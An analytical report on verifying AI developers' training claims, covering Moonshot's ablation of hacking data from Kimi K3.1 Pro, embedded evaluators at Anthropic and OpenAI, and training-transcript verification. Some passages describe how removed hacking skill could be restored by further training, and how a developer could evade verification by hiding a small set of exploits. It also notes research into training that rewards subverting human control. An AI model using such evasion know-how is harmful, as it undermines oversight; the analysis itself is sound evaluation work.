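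Test scores do little to distinguish the three. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes cyber performance as "already rapidly improving" before that model arrived in April 2026. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Hacking skill has risen in many models at about the same time, which is what we would expect if it were a by-product of general progress, but also if several developers had been training for security at once.

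Anthropic already keeps snapshots of a model from various points in training and could run the same hacking test on each. If the score rose mostly during reinforcement learning on ordinary coding, transfer would be the most likely explanation. If the model was already good at hacking after pretraining, the general data would be a better explanation. Training a version of the model without the security material would give more convincing evidence but be far more expensive.

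Anthropic could check whether its claim relies on a narrow meaning without running an experiment. It would only have to define "cybersecurity task" and count the training environments that reward a model for finding, repairing or exploiting a security flaw. If there were none, the word "deliberately" would make little difference to the claim.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot did run an ablation. According to Maier, the company found that its model's hacking skill rose steadily with more post-training, and traced the skill to two sources: security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and security content in the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot removed both from the training of K3.1 Pro, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the model with a version trained on everything.

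Moonshot used an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, with three attempts at each task. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor, K3, had scored 33%.

This is stronger evidence than anything Anthropic offers for Opus 5, because the two versions of K3.1 Pro should differ mainly in the security data, whereas Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in many ways. A company that wanted to advertise a harmless model would also be unlikely to publish a score of 81%, as Moonshot did.

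A drop of 9.5 points can seem larger or smaller depending on how one looks at it. The failure rate exactly doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Allowing three attempts also hides part of the difference, because a weaker model gets two more chances. If the attempts were independent, a model with success rate p on a single attempt would solve a share

1 − (1 − p)³

of the tasks. Scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would then correspond to single-attempt rates of about 54% and 43%, a drop of nearly 12 points. Attempts at the same task are never fully independent, so these rates are only illustrative.

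The version trained on everything was 57.5 points ahead of K3, and removing the data still reduced that lead by only about a sixth. The rest must have come from something that Moonshot left in, and the general coding tasks are the obvious candidate. This also supports the transfer explanation for Opus 5, although the two companies' models may have learned in different ways.

A model with no security data at all might not have scored 81%. A summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers, notes that Moonshot started from the same base model and did no new pretraining. K3 therefore kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. A filter would also struggle to catch every security repair in a large collection of ordinary code. Because Moonshot removed the text and the tasks together, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

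The number of tasks matters too. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be nearly 10 points, about the size of the drop. With 400, it would be about 5 points.

#### How the claim changes when people repeat it

Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the previous sentence, which mentions security tasks in the reinforcement learning. A developer has to build or buy such tasks and add them to the training mix. Perhaps Moonshot intended them to teach defence, or took them in with a large batch of coding tasks, but "nobody trained it on purpose" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

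AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company "reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model". This is accurate if the comparison is with the version trained on everything. But a reader who knows only the released Kimi models would naturally compare K3.1 Pro with K3 and conclude that hacking skill had fallen, when it had risen from 33% to 81% on Moonshot's test.

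### What outsiders can check now

The weights of K3.1 Pro are on Hugging Face, but outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison because they would also need the internal test and the version trained on everything. They can run K3 and K3.1 Pro on other hacking tests and see whether the score rises as much as Moonshot reports. The PyTorchKR summary points out that K3.1 Pro doesn't seem to be simply K3 with more reinforcement learning, since Moonshot also changed the mid-training data. The difference between the two models' scores would therefore reflect both changes.

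Outside organizations have already tested K3, and their results can serve as a baseline. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, gave K3 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 produced no full exploit on any of the 41 tasks. CAISI's 32% and Moonshot's 33% come from different tests, so their closeness is a coincidence. Irregular found K3 considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long operations. AISI also announced that it would test K3 once the model's weights were released. These organizations could give K3.1 Pro the same tests with little extra preparation.

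Such tests could also check Moonshot's main argument for releasing the weights, which is that K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. Opus 5 came out three months before K3.1 Pro, so its 70% on ExploitBench is a reasonable yardstick if the tester uses the same harness and limits. Even if K3.1 Pro scored lower, it might still help attackers more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic got 70% with its safeguards off, but classifiers block most harmful requests from its ordinary customers. People who download K3.1 Pro can run it without any such filter.

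Public weights also allow a more direct check of whether the removal worked. Practice helps a model much more if it hasn't already had some, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. A laboratory with suitable security could give K3 and K3.1 Pro the same short course of security exercises and measure how much each improves. A large gain for K3.1 Pro would suggest that it had lacked practice, as Moonshot says. A small gain would be harder to interpret, because K3.1 Pro has less room to improve.

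The same experiment would show how easily someone could restore the skill. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a similar test that OpenAI ran on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. The company trained gpt-oss on hacking competitions in an agentic coding environment. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a proprietary model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk for hacking. That result was reassuring because gpt-oss started out relatively weak. K3.1 Pro starts from a much higher level, and someone who restored the missing 9.5 points would have the model that Moonshot chose not to release. The main obstacle is the hardware needed to train a model of that size.

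### What a negative claim says about capability

Anthropic made almost the same statement about Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, although their cyber skills were very different, so a reader couldn't have told from the statements alone which model was more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5 was "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" and that any cyber skill the model had probably came from its general capabilities. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges, while Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits and completed 33.7% of the challenges.

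Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same protections against hacking as Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, and justified this by the test results. It didn't treat its claim that the skill was not trained as evidence that the skill was limited.

The claim is more useful for predicting the next model's abilities. If Anthropic did no security training and Opus 5 still improved this much, further general progress will probably make the next model better at hacking too, and a developer can't prevent that just by leaving out security tasks. Moonshot left them out of K3.1 Pro's later training, and the model's score still rose by 48 points.

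## What people with inside access can confirm

Anthropic could check its claim about hacking by searching its list of Opus 5's training environments for security tasks, but outsiders don't have that list. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for a few outside evaluators to work inside their companies. METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete, has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI has also signed agreements with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. Some of these evaluators can see records directly relevant to what training emphasised, although their published assignments are about safety.

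### The records that would settle a claim

| Record | What it would establish | Outsiders who can see at least part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | The share of each kind of text at each stage of training | Apollo Research, for OpenAI data relevant to its questions |
| Environment list, with the number of attempts in each | Which skills the model practised, and how much | METR, by sampling attempts from one OpenAI training run |
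| Computing logs | The share of computing that went to each skill | METR, at Anthropic |
| Purchase contracts | Which tasks the developer bought, when and for how much | Each seller, for its own contracts; financial auditors |
| Planning documents | Whether the developer chose the emphasis deliberately | Possibly METR, at Anthropic |

The EU's AI Office can also ask a developer for documentation on its training methods and design choices.

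Confirming most claims requires more than one of these records. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on 20,000 accounting tasks. The contract might show that the developer bought 20,000, but it may have rejected half of them as faulty. The environment list would show which tasks the developer kept, and the logs would show which ones it used in training.

Someone with inside access could confirm OpenAI's "targeted training for professional environments" by finding one set of office tasks in the training logs and a memo explaining why OpenAI added it. Anthropic's statement that it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks is much harder to confirm, because someone would have to agree with Anthropic on what counts as a cybersecurity task and then search the records of every training stage.

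METR may already have seen the most useful figure, which is how much training compute a developer used for each kind of task. Even the most open developers left this breakdown out of their technical reports. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data it received from Anthropic, which included "training compute in each domain". The quoted passage doesn't define "domain", which could mean a kind of task, such as coding or office work, or something broader.

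### The terms of access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to admit evaluators who would help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams.

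Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organizations.

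Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive than that. The table gives the scope of each agreement, mainly from the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

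| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training rewards models for subverting human control, and whether OpenAI would notice such behaviour (six people, four months) | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; probably also a test of OpenAI's monitoring | Its own findings |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | One report, on released models only |
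| Goodfire | The model's internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out general rules under which the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already published principles for assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If a finding comes from a conversation with an employee, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

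Transluce describes the terms of its access in the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe what is missing essential to the pilot. The right is valuable because if OpenAI refused to let Apollo see a batch of training data, readers would at least learn that Apollo's conclusions didn't cover it. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise.

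None of these agreements calls for a report on which skills the company trained. Apollo comes closest, because it has to look at training tasks and their rewards to find out whether they encourage subversion. But it could answer that question without recording whether the tasks were about spreadsheets or chemistry. METR can set its own priorities within the OpenAI training run that the agreement covers, so it could sort a sample of attempts by subject, though OpenAI might then redact the result.

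The evaluators' earlier work has a similar focus. METR's list of publications to November 2026 includes reviews of risk reports, tests of monitoring systems and evaluations of models before release, but no title about checking what a company had trained a model to do. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a piece titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments", which calls for outsiders to examine training itself.

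### What access added at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a useful test of inside access, because Anthropic had already published its own estimate. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

METR could read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

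Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with the 1.97 figure, but METR judged that it understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

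A training claim can mislead in the same way. A developer could truthfully write that it had trained a model on "coding and professional tasks" when 98% of the training recorded in its logs was coding. Only someone who had seen the logs could tell readers that the wording was misleading.

Access had also exposed a smaller mistake in an earlier report, Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed it and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Someone with only Anthropic's summary of the survey would have had trouble noticing the miscount.

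METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the November assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

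Some of the evidence was new, including scores for unreleased models, which make it hard to argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. To test the second explanation, METR would need training records from the other companies too, because access to one developer can establish what that developer did but not whether its training emphasis was unusual.

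#### What Anthropic redacted

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR had started work in August, so it was probably operating under an earlier agreement.

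Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It gave a similar reason in its October announcement, which listed computing and training information as commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, since rivals could copy how Anthropic divides its computing between kinds of training, and anyone worried about the pace of AI has reason not to want that.

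The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR helps by including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

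Gyges wrote this in September, and METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic's August report. That counts in METR's favour, but perhaps not much, because a finding of faster progress could please investors even if it alarms everyone else. It would count for more if METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic in front of its customers, such as that the company had hardly trained a model for the work it was advertising.

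### Anthropic's review of its own training episodes

Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that it inspected the model's training for strange or harmful behaviour. Automated tools summarised about 1.5 million training episodes from thousands of environments, and Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full.

The review confirms that Opus 5 was trained in a very large number of settings, and the printed extracts identify a few, including agentic coding and maths. The review doesn't give the training mixture, because Anthropic didn't publish the number of episodes on each subject. Anthropic could probably work this out easily, since it already has a summary of each episode and a language model could sort the summaries into coding, office work, maths and so on.

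Even the 400 transcripts would be enough for a rough estimate if Anthropic had chosen them at random. If half were about coding, the estimated share would be 50%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. With 1,000 transcripts, the margin would fall to about 3 points. These would be shares of episodes, not of computing, so a few very long office tasks could still have used more computing than many short coding tasks.

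A sample of 400 is much less useful for checking a claim that some kind of episode is absent. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1.5 million episodes were hacking exercises. A random sample of 400 would have about a 77% chance of containing none. Searching all the summaries would be far more likely to find them, as long as the summaries mentioned hacking.

The review isn't independent, since Anthropic selected the material, wrote the instructions and decided what to publish. Anthropic also used Claude models as readers, and they may share blind spots with the model they were checking. Shared blind spots matter a lot when looking for subtle misbehaviour but less when judging what training emphasised, because it's fairly easy to tell whether a transcript is about a spreadsheet. The main problem for judging emphasis is that Anthropic chooses which results to publish.

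An embedded evaluator could fix this by drawing its own sample and publishing rough shares, such as "between 40% and 60% coding". A range that wide would give competitors little to copy. Anthropic corrected its account of training data in the Opus 4.5 card, so a second check would be worthwhile even if everyone at the company is honest.

### Staff statements, job advertisements and purchases

An employee's statement is most useful when it is specific and confirms something outsiders have found. Amanda Askell's confirmation of the character document that users had recovered from Claude is a good example because it concerned her own area of work.

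Anthropic's explanation for the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview is harder to use. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as concluding, after interviewing the people involved, that the gains it could identify came from "human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive.

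The statement doesn't settle the dispute about what Anthropic trained Mythos on. Beren suspected that Anthropic had used serious reinforcement learning aimed at hacking. People would have designed that training too, so it could count as human research. Anthropic does refer to an "advance", which sounds more like a new method than more hacking tasks, but that is weak evidence.

Apollo can report what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule could make such statements more reliable, because an employee may be out of date or know only one team's work, whereas a formal confirmation commits the company. But OpenAI can refuse to confirm something inconvenient. Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

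Job advertisements are weaker evidence. If a developer advertised for accountants to write training tasks, you could reasonably infer that it wanted to improve a model's accounting, but not whether it hired anyone or which model the tasks were for. A model released two months later would probably have finished most of its training before the new accountants had written much. Advertisements are more useful for guessing what a company will emphasize next.

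Purchases are better evidence because they cost money. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion a year on environments, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the prices Barber and Denain heard. However, the press report was about discussions, not payments, and it doesn't divide the money between coding, office work and other skills.

A seller's contract would show that division for that seller's products. The seller still might not know what happened after delivery, as one founder admitted to Barber and Denain. One company might use the tasks only for testing. Another might buy tasks but build most of its coding environments itself, so its invoices would make office work look like a bigger emphasis than it was.

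### Proving which data produced a model

An evaluator who reads a developer's list of training data has to trust that the list is accurate. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check. The developer gives a verifier a "training transcript", which contains the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's weights that developers routinely save during training). The verifier looks for signs that the transcript is false.

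Repeating the whole training run would cost too much to do often. It wouldn't give exactly the same model either, because of small random differences in how the hardware calculates. The verifier can instead repeat a few short segments. Starting from the weights saved before a segment, W₀, the verifier trains on the data the developer claims to have used and gets new weights, V. It compares these with the developer's next checkpoint, W₁, by calculating

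error = ‖V − W₁‖ / ½(‖V − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If the error is small, the claimed data does lead from one checkpoint to the next. If the developer secretly used different data, V should usually end up further from W₁.

A cheaper test can cover every segment. Choi and colleagues found that models temporarily memorize what they have just trained on. They measured this as

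memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the claimed text,

where loss is how badly the model predicts a text. If a developer claims that the model studied a set of accounting documents between checkpoints 39 and 40, memorization of those documents should jump at checkpoint 40 and then slowly fade. The researchers saw this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million.

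The same effect can reveal data that the developer listed but didn't use. The verifier measures how much the memorization of each text rose during the segment and finds the cutoff that 10% of unseen texts fall below. Suppose 4% of the claimed training texts also fall below it (an invented figure). Dividing 4% by 10% gives 40%, an upper limit on the share of the claimed data that the developer left out. If 1% of the claimed texts would have fallen below the cutoff even if the developer had trained on all of them, the actual share left out is about a third.

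A dishonest developer could try to invent a false training history that ends in the same model. It might choose starting weights close to the finished ones, or create data that pushes the model in a chosen direction. To make this harder, the protocol requires the developer to commit, before training begins, to a random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. It is too late to add this protection to Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra if their developers didn't make such a commitment.

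In the researchers' tests, verification added as little as 1.3% to the computing used in the original training. For the first two stages of MAI-Thinking-1, which took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.3% would be about 9 × 10²² operations. Frontier developers could afford this, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason they don't use the method.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because the verifier has to see the training data and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier who can keep them safe, and leave hiding them from the verifier to future work. Cryptography could in principle prove the result of a training run, but Choi and colleagues considered it too slow to be practical.

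The method is also not guaranteed to catch a clever cheat. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics and a starting point. The tests caught the attacks known in 2023, on models thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3. They work best when a large part of the data is false, and would probably miss a change to only a few items. A developer that hid a small collection of hacking exercises in a huge training set might therefore pass.

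The protocol is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, which makes up much of a model's agentic training. It assumes a fixed list of training texts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts during training. The transcript would have to include those attempts, what the tools returned and how the software scored them. Even then, the memorization test wouldn't work as designed, because training makes the model less likely to repeat the actions in failed attempts. A verifier might conclude that the model had never trained on those attempts.

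Embedded evaluators could try a limited version now for ordinary training text. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers selected checkpoints and relevant training data, which are the main materials for the memorization test. If OpenAI said that it had trained one of those models on worked examples of office tasks at a certain stage, Apollo could check whether the model's memorization of the examples rose sharply at that point. Apollo could run the test on OpenAI's own computers, so the data would stay with OpenAI.

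## How far a training claim should change an estimate of capability

Few readers will see a training log or talk to someone who has. They have to make decisions, such as whether to pay for the model, using only the developer's claim and perhaps a test result. They need a way to judge how much the claim should change what they expect the model to do.

### Comparing two probabilities

Suppose a company wants a model for agentic work and decides that "strong" means finishing at least 70 of 100 typical jobs from its own offices. Before reading anything about a new model, it puts the chance that the model is strong at 50%. The developer then announces that the model is "built for agents". The company should ask how likely the developer would be to write this if the model were strong, and how likely if it weren't. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

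LR = P(claim | strong) / P(claim | not strong).

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and odds of *o* correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o). The table shows this calculation for three kinds of evidence, using illustrative guesses for all the probabilities.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the model is strong | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Estimate rises from 50% to | Estimate rises from 20% to |
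|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general statement, "built for agents" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% | 23% |
| A detailed account of the training that others can reproduce | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| A pass on a private, independent test | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 | 86% | 60% |

A general claim such as "built for agents" should hardly change the estimate, because nearly every developer would make it anyway. It is close to what Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a "neutral" signal, one that is equally likely whatever the truth is. The strength of evidence can be measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Milgrom also proved that this ratio ranks evidence in the same order whatever a reader believed beforehand, so an optimist and a sceptic about the model can still agree on which evidence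 is stronger.

A detailed account is strong evidence of capability because developers of strong models are more likely to publish one than developers of weak models, even though most developers in either group wouldn't. The 0.10 for weak models is above zero because a developer can truthfully describe training that failed. For example, Le and colleagues' bug-fixing runs raised the solve rate by less than a percentage point.

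The private test gets 0.90 rather than 1 because a good test can miss a real gain. Artificial Analysis's index apparently missed one in GPT-6 Astra until the firm rebuilt the index. The Korean news report *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) describes how the unchanged score caused surprise because early reviews had praised Astra's agentic work.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so it helps to try other values. If developers of weak models wrote "built for agents" only 70% of the time, the estimate would rise to 58% instead of 54%, which would rarely change a decision. The estimate based on a detailed account is more sensitive to the assumed probabilities. If developers of weak models published a detailed account 20% of the time, the ratio would halve and the estimate would reach only 67%.

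### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying all three ratios gives 28.5, which would raise the estimate from 50% to 97%. That is too confident. Ratios multiply only if, once we know whether the model is strong, seeing one piece of evidence doesn't make another more or less likely. The correct calculation for two pieces, A and B, is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × P(B | A, strong) / P(B | A, not strong).

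A developer that publishes a detailed account of agentic training will almost certainly also describe the model as "built for agents", whether or not the training worked. For a reader who already has the detailed account, that phrase has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds no evidence of capability. A news article that repeats the announcement adds none either.

A private test can also overlap with the developer's account, even when the tester is independent. Suppose the developer trained on thousands of tasks in the same format as the test. The model may have learned the format better than the work, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions. Among models with such an account, perhaps 95% of the strong ones would pass, but so would 50% of the weak ones (again, illustrative figures). The ratio for a pass is then 1.9 instead of 6. Together with the account,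 the pass raises the estimate to 88%. Multiplying 4 by 6 would give 96%, making the chance of being wrong look a third as large as it is.

### What a costless statement can convey

Economists call statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check "cheap talk". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that, under standard assumptions, a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome reveals only which range the truth lies in.

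A simple version of their model shows why. Put a model's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The customer wants an accurate estimate, and the developer wants the customer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the developer gave exact numbers, it would add 0.1 and the customer would learn to subtract it, so exact numbers can't stay honest. Two vague messages can, with the dividing line at

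½ − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3.

A customer who hears "basic" assumes 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "strong" assumes 0.65, the middle of the upper range. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants the customer to assume 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers below 0.3 do better with "basic", and those above it with "strong". If developers wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the dividing line would fall to zero and customers would learn nothing from the choice of word.

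Most launch pages are closer to that last case, because a developer usually wants customers to think as highly of its model as possible. But its interests are sometimes closer to the customer's. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on the subject notes that when both sides want the same thing, even messages that take no money or effort to send can reveal everything. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it recommended the Astra version for the hardest projects and the Sol version for everyday work. OpenAI gains little from sending a customer to the wrong version, since that customer may leave. This makes the recommendation more informative than "built for agents", although OpenAI charges four times as much for Astra's output.

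Few claims by large companies are completely costless, because a false one can lead to fines and lost customers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to claims that can't be false. "Built for office work" is close to cheap talk because hardly anything could prove it wrong, while "Trained on 20,000 accounting tasks" is much closer to the other end.

### Why silence should reveal weakness

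At the other end of the continuum, a seller can hide information but can't misreport it. Milgrom showed that hiding it then fails. Suppose four developers have models that complete 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of a set of accounting tasks. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 50%. The developer at 80% gains by publishing its score, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 40%. Now the developer at 60% gains by publishing, and then the one at 40%. Only the weakest stays silent, and customers can infer its score from that.

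Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently in 1981. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, lists two conditions that the result requires besides verifiable claims: customers know that the seller has the information, and disclosing it costs nothing. According to the slides, if either condition fails, silence no longer implies the worst. In the example, suppose that publishing cost a developer the equivalent of 25 points. The developers at 40% and 20% could then both stay silent. Customers would assume 30%, their average, and the developer at 40% would end up with only 15 by publishing.

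AI developers meet these conditions unevenly. Customers can safely assume that OpenAI knows how well Astra does on well-known office tests, but not that it knows how much its "targeted training" contributed to the results, because finding out would require an expensive ablation.

Outsiders can't verify most training claims, and even test scores are harder to verify than they seem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 202 omitted at least one of two basic settings, the randomness of the model's output and its maximum length. Reported scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Organizations other than developers published 87% of the 213 results, so they were responsible for most of the omissions.

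#### Silence that protects a strength

Disclosure can also harm a developer when rivals learn from it, and this harm may be greatest for the strongest developers. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system and can publish proof of it. The warning helps others defend themselves, but a rival may also take it as a sign of the laboratory's progress and speed up. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose, so it publishes less often.

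Some invented numbers that satisfy Ding's equations show how large the effect could be. Suppose half the laboratories that find such a danger are in the lead. A warning is worth 6 units to the laboratory that gives it, but the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and a leading laboratory then loses 8 units while any other loses 2. On average, a leader gains 2 units from warning and the others gain 5. Preparing the warning uses up between 0 and 20 units, spread evenly across laboratories, and a laboratory publishes only if it would still gain. Leaders therefore publish 10% of the time and the others 25%. Among laboratories with such a finding, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 for being in the lead, so an observer who sees one should lower the estimated probability that the laboratory leads from 50% to 29%.

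Ding's argument about safety warnings is theoretical, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. But rivals do react to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The result also depends on the lead being small enough to overtake. If the lead would make rivals give up, a strong laboratory would want to publish.

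A detailed account of training probably helps rivals more than a warning does, because it gives them a method to copy as well as a hint of progress. Strong developers therefore have a good reason not to publish such an account.

Developers can also choose to be consistently uninformative. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, describes firms that conceal some good news along with the bad so that people learn to infer nothing from their silence. Anthropic and OpenAI reuse their training sections from card to card, which has the same effect, though not necessarily for the same reason. If a section omits coding even when the model is excellent at it, readers can't treat the omission of law as evidence that the model is weak at law.

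Very strong sellers may not bother to disclose. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study of restaurant hygiene in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't post their ratings, but those rated a little lower did, to stand out from the ones below them.

The absence of a claim should lower the estimate more when the claim would have been very easy to make. If, as in the first table, 95% of developers with strong models and 80% of those with weak ones write "built for agents", then 5% and 20% don't. The ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, so a missing statement would lower the estimate from 50% to 20%. For a missing detailed account, the ratio is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, which would lower the estimate only to 40%.

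### How reported scores compare with independent reruns

Although outsiders can't repeat a developer's training, they can rerun its tests. Three comparisons show how far the scores developers report differ from those other people get. Epoch AI compared scores for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compares 194 pairs of reported and independent scores. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a technical report on a small open model, describes a rerun of the tests behind its competitors' published results.

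| Comparison | Size of the gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 8 models on one test | Average of 0.7 points | Reported score higher for 6 of 8 |
| Donahue, 194 pairs on 15 tests | Average of 5.0 points | Reported scores higher on average |
| *dQwen3.5*, 18 scores | Median of about 2 points, ignoring direction | Reported score higher in all 6 results on two coding tests |

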